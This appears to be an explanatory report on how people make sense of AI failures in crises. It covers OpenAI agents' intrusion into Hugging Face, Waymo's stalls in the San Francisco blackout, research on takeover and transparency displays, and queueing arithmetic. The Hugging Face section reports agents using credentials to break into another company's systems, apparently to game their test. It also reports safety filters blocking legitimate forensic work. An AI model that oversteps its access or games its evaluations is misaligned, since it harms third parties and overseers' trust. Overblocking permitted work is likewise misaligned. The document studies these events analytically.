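On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had been inside part of its systems. In the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the responders matched the intrusion to a frame they already had, the "agentic attacker" that the security industry had been forecasting. This is an outsider who uses AI agents to carry out a break-in from start to finish. The responders informed the police.

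They said they did not know which AI model was involved. They suggested it might be a commercial model whose user had got round its safety rules, or a freely available model with no such rules. These guesses were sensible but wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, and were taking part in one of its own tests.

The size of the log, more than 17,000 actions, made the responders' work harder. Reading that many at 30 seconds each would take a person over 140 hours, so Hugging Face used AI agents and finished in hours. It tried commercial models first, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. This was a second AI failure during the first. The software was working as its makers intended but did not produce the analysis the responders needed. They switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines.

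The software also helped interpret the events by separating real damage from what Hugging Face called "decoy activity", a term that implies someone meant to mislead. According to Fortune (2026), the company reported in a longer analysis later in July that most of the actions had failed. Some of the apparent decoys may have been just failed attempts, which look deliberate to anyone who already thinks a clever attacker is behind them.

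Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, compiled a timeline from a video in which OpenAI described the events. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, apparently without realising that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, its staff found internal evidence that the agents had been using Hugging Face credentials. The next day they made a routine request for Hugging Face to revoke those credentials and learned that it already had, because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realised from this reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

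On the day OpenAI made that connection, the public still did not know who was behind the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, more than a week after the attack had ended.

Later reports changed other parts of the story. The security news site breached.company lists three errors in early coverage, including its own. One was the claim that a single agent carried out the intrusion over a single weekend. The reconstruction that skybrian quotes from Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside the company's systems, so the original "weekend" was a fair description of part of the event.

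The reported number of agents changed more. In late July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) referred to two agents and named two OpenAI models. This seems to confuse models with agents, since one model can run as hundreds of agents at once. In August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face's first notice had already described a swarm of activity, so the press was also partly responsible for the picture of a lone AI hacker.

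Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that the public account changed because the evidence did, and that the cautious first notice was appropriate. This seems right, since Hugging Face had revoked the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines before anyone knew whose agents they were. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the speed and autonomy as new but the moves as familiar. A frame can be wrong about who is responsible and still be good enough for the next few hours' work. However, the initial frame did not allow responders to predict what the agents would do next or to know whom to call.

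### What AI adds to the problem

Little research examines how teams make sense of an AI failure in an actual crisis. Comes reviewed 101 articles on human-centred AI and argues that this research neglects situations that combine complexity, ambiguity and time pressure. The three cases therefore provide much of the evidence, and only two of them involve AI.

People can replace a wrong frame only if they have another, and they often seem to lack a suitable one when an AI system fails. The Hugging Face responders considered two explanations and neither was right, even though their company has expertise in the field. Familiar categories help less with agents. An agent that pursues a test score through another company's computers does not fit well as a "software fault", which suggests something that repeats or stops, or as an "attacker", which suggests a person with a plan.

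People tend to explain an AI system's surprising behavior by human motives, and up to a point this works. Hugging Face came to believe that the agents were trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers, as quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. Either explanation is more useful for prediction than "malice" because it is tied to the task that OpenAI had set. From either one, a responder could infer which files the agents were likely to look for, and that a ransom demand was unlikely.

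Inferring an AI system's motives from the character of a human who might have done the same thing is misleading. Schneier asks how people would have interpreted the attack if the model had been Chinese. Many would probably have seen espionage, even though the log would have been identical. Kinder interpretations have the same weakness. Fortune wrote in a heading that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee was at least describing a pattern of actions he had examined. A claim about what the agents knew is much harder to check, and their own account would not settle it.

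Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, argues that people can anticipate their colleagues because they have long experience of how humans go about a job. AI agents can do the same job in ways no colleague would consider, and he expects them to become harder to anticipate as models improve. This is a forecast by an engineer with long experience of system failures, and he has no data for it yet. Even if the forecast is wrong, a manager who asks what a sensible person would do next will look in the wrong place if the agent does something no sensible person would do.

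The evidence may also belong to someone else. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done on its systems and OpenAI could see what it had asked them to do, but neither could identify the event until they compared credentials. In San Francisco, regulators depended on Cruise for the recording of its own car's behaviour. The Air France investigators waited nearly two years for the flight recorders to be recovered from the bottom of the Atlantic, but they had an established right to investigate and a device designed to preserve the evidence. An organisation hit by someone else's AI agents may not know whose records to ask for.

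Distributed situation awareness describes this quite well, except that a company whose system has caused harm may be slow to share what it knows, because it has lawyers, customers and competitors to think about. In a cockpit or control room, people who each have part of the information usually want to combine it. The longer the company waits, the longer everyone else works with an incomplete understanding of what happened.

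AI agents can make the evidence harder to interpret even when it all belongs to one organisation. Hochstein imagines a company that lets AI agents respond first when its computer systems fail. The agents try to repair a difficult fault but make it worse before a person joins in. That person has to understand the original fault, what the agents changed, and how the two interact, possibly while the agents are still making changes.

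The flood room could easily face the same problem. Suppose the pump software has moved water between three districts before it alerts the manager. The river levels on his screen now reflect the rain, the fallen trees and the pumps. If the software kept a record of when it moved each pump, he can compare the levels before and after to work out how much of the rise is natural. Without that record, he can't tell from the levels whether a drop is due to the pumps working or the jam upstream holding back more water.

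## Taking over when the AI system stops or asks for help

If the pump software in the flood control room stops, the manager has to run the pumps himself. He needs to know the current state of the pumps and the river, why the software stopped, how long he has before things get worse, and what he can still do.

| What he needs to know | On a quiet night | During the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Six pumps, all at the depot | Six pumps in three districts, two of them on lorries, and a gauge nobody trusts |
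| Reason for the handover | One pump has a flat battery | The software has lost the gauge data, or its planned roads are under water, or both |
| Time left | Until morning | Perhaps 20 minutes before the river tops the wall |
| Options | Any pump can go anywhere | Two roads are closed, and draining one street may flood another |

In the crisis, the operator has less time and more to find out, because the storm that stopped the software also closed the roads, moved the pumps and set the phones ringing.

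In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) drew up 57 categories of information from more than 60 existing displays. They asked nine experts which ones a remote operator needs at each stage of taking over a self-driving vehicle and handing it back. An operator could not read all 57 in an emergency, so a handover message has to leave most of them out.

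### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

Most measurements of handover come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. *When Context Dominates*, a 2026 paper on driver readiness, divides a successful takeover into regaining awareness, interpreting the request and physically returning to the controls. Drivers can return to the controls well before they understand what is happening on the road.

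Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers use different endpoints when measuring takeover time. Some measure until the driver's hands reach the wheel. This time varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is mostly a reflex. Liang and colleagues measure until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which takeover took an average of 2.72 seconds, though averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

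Drivers probably start steering before they understand what is around them. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. If this average and the average takeover time applied to the same driver, she would steer for about four seconds before she knew what was around her. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments.

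A quick response doesn't show that a driver was ready, because people act sooner when they have less time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average to respond with a three-second warning and 3.47 seconds with an eleven-second warning. Drivers also respond more slowly in heavy traffic. In another experiment on their list, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

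*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and switched modes faster at the start of a takeover. Their later, deliberate responses depended more on spare mental capacity, and awareness added little to predictions of them. This is a concern in a crisis, which uses up spare capacity even in people who have followed events closely.

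Researchers recommend warning times for drivers that range from 5 to 15 seconds. A driver who sees nothing wrong may treat a very early request as a false alarm, so a longer warning is not always better. We can't infer from these figures how long a flood manager needs, because he may have to phone three districts to find his pumps, while a driver can see the problem through the windscreen.

### The San Francisco blackout

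On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. But a car would sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it could go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days.

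In each check, staff took over one decision but not the driving. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but in the evening requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

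| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals go dark. Waymo's cars cope for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 | Requests rise well above their usual level and replies slow down |
| 5:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue, near a fire. One is still on hold at 5:53 |
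| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports of problems with driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, but only 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stops per car. Accounts of the evening, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, often give the number of stops as the number of cars, saying that more than 1,500 stalled. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of all the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

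People had to retrieve the other cars in person. SFCTA counts at least 63 such retrievals. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks carried out 62 retrievals, and that first responders moved a car in two cases.

The firefighters couldn't see the queue that the car's request was in. A stopped car with its hazard lights on looks the same whether the reply will come in ten seconds or half an hour, so a crew can't easily decide whether to wait or find another way. Trying to get the car moved takes people away from the emergency. According to SFMTA, firefighters try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

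Dispatchers knew where the blocked crews were but could not find out when anyone would help. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Meanwhile, the emergency line was receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars.

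The city also seems to have learned late that the service had stopped. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), a republished San Francisco Chronicle story, describes text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive. At 5:46 he told her that a car was blocking a fire engine. At 8:24 she replied that her staff had cleared all the locations before seven and had said they would tell him. He then asked whether the cars were completely off the roads.

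Waymo's remote staff received the requests but may not have quickly realised what the number of requests meant. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which suggests that it had no such alert that evening. A request about a traffic light also may not show staff that an ambulance is stuck behind the car. Afterwards, Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four.

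Waymo now marks areas that have lost power, so cars there need to ask for confirmation less often. When a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned the company on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised. They described more training for hotline staff, a system for dealing with urgent problems first, and better staffing during major incidents.

They would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many staff the company had added, when it would have enough to guarantee faster replies, or what the ratio of remote staff to cars was. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) had reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but this doesn't show how many were working during the blackout. At the hearing, Waymo also would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages to the cars' software, as the city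 had asked.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had refused in January to reveal even the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the number three weeks later. The city still doesn't have access to the length and location of each stop, so it can't check whether the changes would have kept the ambulance moving.

### How a backlog grows

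Queueing arithmetic explains how a fleet can cope for hours and then stall. The load on the remote staff is

load = (requests per minute × minutes per request) / number of staff.

If the load is below 1, staff can keep up on average. Above 1, requests arrive faster than they can answer them. Take an invented company with 1,000 cars and 20 staff, who need one minute for each request:

| Each car asks once every | Requests per minute | Load | What happens |
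|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8.3 | 0.42 | Staff keep up easily |
| 50 minutes | 20 | 1 | Staff have no time to spare |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 5 | The backlog initially grows by 80 requests a minute |

Requests can more than double from their ordinary level before the staff run out of time. Until then, almost every car gets a quick answer and the operation seems to be working well. Something similar may have happened in San Francisco between noon and five, although Waymo has not published the data that would confirm it.

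The backlog grows by 80 a minute only at first, because a waiting car doesn't send another request. After ten minutes, about 500 cars would be waiting, not 800. The backlog stops growing when only 200 cars are still moving, because together they send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 800 cars each wait about 40 minutes.

Even if the power came back at that point and every moving car returned to one request every two hours, the staff would still need almost an hour to clear the queue. A delay like this could be one reason reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended its service.

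The example also assumes that people work as quickly under pressure as on a calm day. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) reports an experiment in which remote operators who faced four requests at once left them unattended for longer on average than those who faced one. If the invented company's staff slowed to two minutes per request, the load would rise from 5 to 10, and eventually 900 cars would be stuck for about 90 minutes each.

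### What the remedies cost

The company could keep all of its safety checks if it had more staff, but it would need 100 people instead of 20 just to bring the load down from 5 to 1. On an ordinary day, those 100 would be busy only 8% of the time, so they would be expensive and out of practice. On-call staff would cost less, but if they took 15 minutes to log in, more than 600 cars would already be waiting.

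Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff during a catastrophic failure, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). These staff would also need the authority to act. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that Waymo's ordinary remote assistants only advise the cars, and only a separate event response team can move a stopped one. A California law now requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, but this helps little if that person can't move the car.

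Triage needs no new staff. If one request in 20 came from a car blocking an emergency crew, there would be five such requests a minute at first, and 20 people could answer them almost immediately. Everyone else would wait longer, because triage changes the order of the work without reducing it. The staff would also have to know which cars were blocking crews. In San Francisco, the firefighters and dispatchers had that information, and some of them were on hold.

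The company could instead let the cars make more decisions without requesting help. If each car handled five out of six dark signals that it would previously have requested help with, it would send one request an hour and the load would fall to 0.83. Waymo's blackout marking does essentially this. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check.

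The risk of dropping checks depends on how many mistakes they prevent. Suppose they stop one dangerous crossing in every 1,000 requests. At 100 requests a minute, dropping five-sixths of the checks would allow one dangerous crossing about every 12 minutes across the fleet. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show how many mistakes the checks prevent, since the cars may have asked for help at the hardest junctions. A car is also sometimes better left stalled. In the Cruise collision, a car moved off with a person underneath it. But human confirmation is imperfect too. Senator Markey's office (2026) says a federal investigation involving a Waymo car casts doubt on the industry's claim that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff.

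Stopping the service early is useful because nobody has to understand the cause first. If the invented company told every car to pull over five minutes into the surge, about 315 cars would be waiting for an answer, and staff could clear them in 16 minutes. At ten minutes, about 500 cars would be waiting, and clearing them would take 25 minutes. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged.

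If a company stops its service early, passengers have to finish their journeys some other way, possibly while buses are stuck too. The cars need somewhere safe to park, and any that head for the depot may cross more intersections where the traffic lights are out and send more requests for help. A cautious company would also sometimes shut down during an outage that its fleet could have handled, such as the smaller ones that Waymo says its cars got through.

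For a problem the company has foreseen, the best first step seems to be to reduce unnecessary requests, then triage the rest. For a problem it has not foreseen, it needs a stopping rule that takes effect before the load reaches 1. A fleet can also get stuck without a blackout. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports gridlock involving Waymo cars during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, and marking areas without power may not help with that.

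The company loses fares if it stops early, and other people bear much of the harm if it stops late. A new state law should change this a little. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that from July 2028 companies will face fines if their cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. This limit is generous, given that the first firefighters reached the fire near Grant Avenue in four minutes.

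## Displays that show what the AI system is doing and why

If a car stopped by the San Francisco blackout had displayed "Waiting for remote approval, 23rd in the queue", firefighters could have decided at once to go round it. Researchers call this kind of information transparency, the continuous display of what an AI system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. (An explanation is narrower, because it accounts for one particular output.)

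### Three levels of information

The best-known model of transparency comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) uses Endsley's three levels of awareness to set out what a display should show. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects, how likely they are, and how uncertain the projection is.

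Suppose the flooded town uses software to send out ambulances. At 02:30 a resident of 14 Mill Lane reports chest pain, and the software picks Ambulance 7. The dispatcher's screen might look like this:

| Level | What the screen shows | A failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Sending Ambulance 7 to 14 Mill Lane by Station Road. Goal: earliest arrival. Position updated 02:31 | The software has picked the wrong address, or the ambulance's position has stopped updating |
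| 2. Reasons | Ambulance 3 is closer but has no paramedic. Mill Lane is open, according to the flood map | The lane is under water |
| 3. Projected outcomes | Arrives 02:41, probably between 02:38 and 02:50. No ambulance east of the river until 03:15 | The plan leaves half the town without cover |

Only level 2 would reveal tonight's problem in time. The action at level 1 looks right, since a patient on Mill Lane needs an ambulance. The arrival time at level 3 looks reassuring because it is based on the same false map. It will reveal the error only when 02:50 passes and nobody has reached the patient.

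In Endsley's theory, the higher levels of awareness build on the lower ones. Chen and colleagues treat their levels of transparency as separate, so a designer can leave one out. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3). On Mill Lane, leaving out level 2 would remove the line about the flood map and leave a sensible action with an arrival time that looks certain. It would be safer to keep the assumption most likely to be wrong in a flood, although someone has to identify it beforehand.

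None of the three levels protects the dispatcher if the system displays false information about itself, because all the lines come from the software whose error she is trying to find. Even the time stamp helps only if it records when the ambulance last sent its position, not when the screen last refreshed.

Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to always increase trust. A good display should make people trust an unreliable system less. The test of a display is therefore whether people accept the system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice.

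### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

In an influential experiment, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) applied this test to unmanned vehicles. Participants directed a mixed group of vehicles while a software agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. One block showed basic information about the plans, another added the agent's reasons, and a third also added projected outcomes and uncertainty. In each block, the agent was wrong on three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, so each participant judged 15 correct recommendations and 9 wrong ones in total.

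Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, but workload and response time did not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) adds that participants were best at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice when they had all three levels of transparency.

A replication by Kimberly Stowers and colleagues, also described in the 2018 review, separated uncertainty from the other projections. Participants again performed best with everything on the screen, but they took longer to decide. The researchers had also moved much of the extra information from the map to a panel below it, which may have caused part of the delay because participants had to look in two places. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports a similar tradeoff in an interface based on the same model. Performance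 rose when the display included uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall.

Later work found a less obvious drawback, which is that transparency can make people more inclined to agree with the system. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites two experiments that found this effect. Participants also became better at telling good advice from bad, but mostly because they accepted more of the correct advice. The paper also cites an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which participants with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice.

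Overall accuracy can hide this. If r is the share of advice that is right, A the share of right advice that people accept, and R the share of wrong advice that they reject, then

accuracy = rA + (1 − r)R.

Take an invented display that raises A from 80% to 90% but lowers R from 60% to 50%:

| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy with the old display | Accuracy with the new display |
|---|---|---|
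| 75% | 75% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 68% | 66% |

The new display looks like an improvement in a test where 75% of the advice is right, but the team would do better without it in a crisis that makes most of the advice wrong. Anyone choosing a display for emergencies should therefore ask for the two rates separately.

The 2024 study itself had better results. In it, 131 undergraduates each judged 200 recommendations about unmanned vehicles, with at most 25 seconds for each. The recommendations were right 75% of the time. When the system was more transparent, the students used its advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. This is evidence that extra information doesn't have to slow people down. But the students had no second task or phone calls to interrupt them, and 25 seconds may be generous for choosing between two plans.

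In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants knew in advance how reliable the system would be in each block. More transparency helped them reject wrong advice in the low-reliability blocks, where the system was wrong three times in eight, but did not prevent overreliance when reliability was high. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that participants had not looked closely at the information. Control rooms are unlikely to buy such an unreliable system, so their staff will probably behave like participants in the high-reliability blocks.

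### Robots and convoys

Chen's group also tested displays for a small robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants monitored the robot's display while watching a simulated environment for threats. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, participants who saw all three levels understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better than those who saw only the first two. The differences were small, accounting for about 6% or 7% of the variation in scores. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve awareness further.

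Another of their examples shows that adding one detail to an explanation can remove its benefit. Participants guided a convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader, which recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason with the age of the report, "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". When participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason alone reduced complacency and improved their choices. When the age was added, they behaved much like people who had received no reason.

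Fog reported an hour ago could since have lifted or worsened, and participants had no good way to tell which. A time stamp is still worth showing, because a frozen flood map looks normal without one. But a message such as "gauge silent for 40 minutes, normally reports every 5" is much easier to interpret than the data's age alone.

In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons did not clearly help anyone. People who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when it gave them. If the dispatcher can already see that a road is under water, explaining why the software avoided it adds little.

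### Three experiments with nuclear crews

Many of these participants were students with no experience of the job. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, used licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual components. The researchers showed its activity beside the components on the plant display, and in the second experiment some crews also received spoken feedback. The crews responded faster to upsets, noticed more deviations and found the task less complex. In the second experiment, they rated their awareness higher when the feedback identified both the failed equipment and the cause of the failure. These self-ratings may partly reflect confidence.

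The third experiment used more independent automation, which carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant. Crews either worked out its progress from the plant's readings or had separate displays of what it had done and was doing. The displays did not improve the crews' awareness, workload or success in reaching their goals. Crews who had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked information less often.

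This negative result is important because start-up automation is more like an AI agent than a valve controller is. Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that transparency will help with agents. However, the third experiment changed where the information appeared as well as the kind of automation, so the experiments don't separate the effects of the two changes. The new displays may have drawn the crews' attention away from the plant, in which case putting the same information beside the pumps and valves might have worked better.

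### Few tests of failure

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, more than half of them military. They found an overall trend in favour of transparency, but the results depended on what participants had to do:

| Participants' task | Experiments | Overall result |
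|---|---|---|
| Judge the system's proposals | 6 | Better decisions without more workload; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise, and step in when needed | 5 | Moderate benefits, apart from the third nuclear experiment |
| Monitor only | 6 | No clear pattern |

Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement and others found no effect. Twelve of the 17 used participants who were not experts in the job, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

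None of the 17 studies examined a system that failed in real use. The six monitoring experiments could not show whether a display helps someone recover from a failure, because participants never had to intervene. In the six experiments on proposals, errors were part of the task. Someone who has just seen the software fail in two of five missions will check its work on the sixth more carefully than a forecaster will check a model that has been right for months.

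The remaining five studies, on supervision, come closest to studying a failure. In one, participants had to put a robot back on its track. In the nuclear study, crews handled upsets in the simulated plant. This study is the most relevant to a crisis, although a plant can go wrong while its automation works correctly. So at most five of the 17 studies required anyone to step in, and none of the published summaries describes an unannounced failure after a long period of reliable service.

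More recent work has tested experts. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a collision avoidance system. The related thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on awareness and task performance in collision avoidance but none on workload. Interpreting a system's information is quite different from taking control of the ship after the system fails.

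The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a real failure involving hidden automation, but there was no transparent version for comparison. Boeing's MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes how Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and gave pilots no way to infer what it was doing.

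A level 1 message that MCAS was lowering the nose would have identified the system the pilots were fighting. A level 2 message with the sensor reading MCAS was acting on would have given them a reason to distrust MCAS. Skraaning and colleagues think such information could have helped enormously. This seems likely, but we cannot tell from the crashes how the pilots would have handled one more message among the other alerts, particularly without training in how to respond to it.

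Hidden automation is sometimes the right choice. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which silently corrects skids in cars and saves thousands of lives a year. A skidding driver has no time to read an explanation of what the system is doing. The design also doesn't rely on the driver to correct the software, whereas Boeing relied on pilots to step in if MCAS misfired.

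### Displaying uncertainty

Even people who know that a forecast is uncertain may not know what to do about it. Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier research that ranges usually work better than numerical probabilities, and graphics better than numbers, although they admit that the literature is far from clear. In an air traffic study they cite, markings that showed the limits of uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading helped more than a single probability did. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

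People have particular trouble with high probabilities. A rise from 95% to 99% in the chance that an ambulance arrives on time looks slight, but it reduces late arrivals from one in 20 to one in 100.

Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays give the chance of success, because people take more risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. This recommendation is less convincing for ambulances, because "10% chance of arriving too late" might prompt the dispatcher to send a second crew, while "90% chance of arriving in time" sounds like good news. A display could show both figures in very little space.

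It also helps to distinguish doubt about a circumstance, such as "Fog may slow this vehicle," from doubt about the whole recommendation. The 2024 experiment tested the second kind by telling some participants whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. Overall, these labels had no effect on how accurately participants used the advice, and more transparency did not make the labels work better. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that when the stated confidence was lower, participants rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice.

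McGuirl and Sarter found a related problem in 2006, when they gave pilots a display of an automated system's confidence in its assessments of ice on the aircraft. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. But a common strategy among them was to disagree with every low-confidence recommendation, including correct ones.

A general confidence label encourages people to doubt the system without giving them anything to check. Stating a specific assumption, such as "Arrival time assumes Mill Lane is open", might work better because the dispatcher can radio the field crew to ask whether the road is open.

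### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

A system can also give a wrong answer with high confidence because its training data included nothing like tonight's event. The flood model was trained on past storms, in which a low gauge reading usually meant little or no flooding. The National Academies point out that transparency helps only once a person is paying attention to the AI system, and call for ways to detect situations that the system is not trained to handle.

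One standard method measures how far a new case lies from the training cases. With two inputs, rainfall and the level at the river gauge, it works like this:

1. The builders calculate the average and standard deviation (the typical spread) of each input across past storms. They also calculate the correlation between the two, ρ.
2. For each new case, the software works out how many standard deviations each input is from its average. Call these z₁ for rain and z₂ for the river.
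3. It combines them into a squared distance, D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).
4. It gives a warning if D² is above a threshold. If both inputs follow a bell curve, only 1% of ordinary cases exceed 9.2.

Suppose that tonight's rain is 2 standard deviations above average and the river is 0.5 below. Neither reading is very strange by itself. But if heavy rain nearly always raises this river, with a correlation of 0.9, the combination is extremely unusual:

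D² = (4 + 1.8 + 0.25) / 0.19 ≈ 32.

The software would warn the forecaster, and she might send someone to look for a blockage. In a valley where dry ground often soaks up the rain, the correlation might be only 0.3. The same readings would then give a D² of about 5.3, and the software would not warn her, although the trees blocking the river would be just as dangerous.

The method can assess only the inputs it receives. If the software reads the gauge but not the rain, D² is just 0.25 and the night looks ordinary. Similarly, a road closure that the ambulance software has not received will not make its next route look unusual. The method also measures how familiar the inputs are, not whether the forecast is right.

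Systems that work with images have too many inputs for this simple version, so developers often measure the distance between patterns inside the model. An unfamiliar image can still produce a familiar pattern. Other models directly estimate how probable an image is, but Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those they were trained on.

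Developers can also train several models and warn people when the models' predictions differ widely. In the flood room, though, five models that relied on the blocked gauge could all predict 3.1 metres, and no warning would appear.

Frequent warnings also cause problems. A model that updates every five minutes makes 288 forecasts a day, so a 1% threshold would produce about three false warnings on an average day. These would tend to cluster in unusual weather. In the worst storm for 50 years, every forecast might carry a warning, which would be accurate but wouldn't help people decide which forecasts to doubt. The experiments on confidence also suggest that some people would reject every forecast with a warning, even though forecasts for unfamiliar cases can be correct. A more useful warning would describe the mismatch, such as "Heavy rain but low river at the footbridge gauge. Check for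 a blockage."

### When the screen is already full

All these additions take up the attention of people who are already busy. Chen and colleagues expected transparency to increase workload, although they thought software could offset some of the increase by calculating projections that people would otherwise work out themselves. Skraaning and colleagues regard information overload as almost certain if designers try to show everything an advanced system does.

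The experiments only partly support this objection. Just two of the 17 studies reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues found an increase in workload. One found that people looked at the display for longer, and in the other the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, perhaps because there was more text to read. But these studies did not involve emergencies. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes performance as best at moderate workload and worse at either extreme, so an addition to the display that is harmless in a quiet laboratory could impair the performance of someone already close to their limit.

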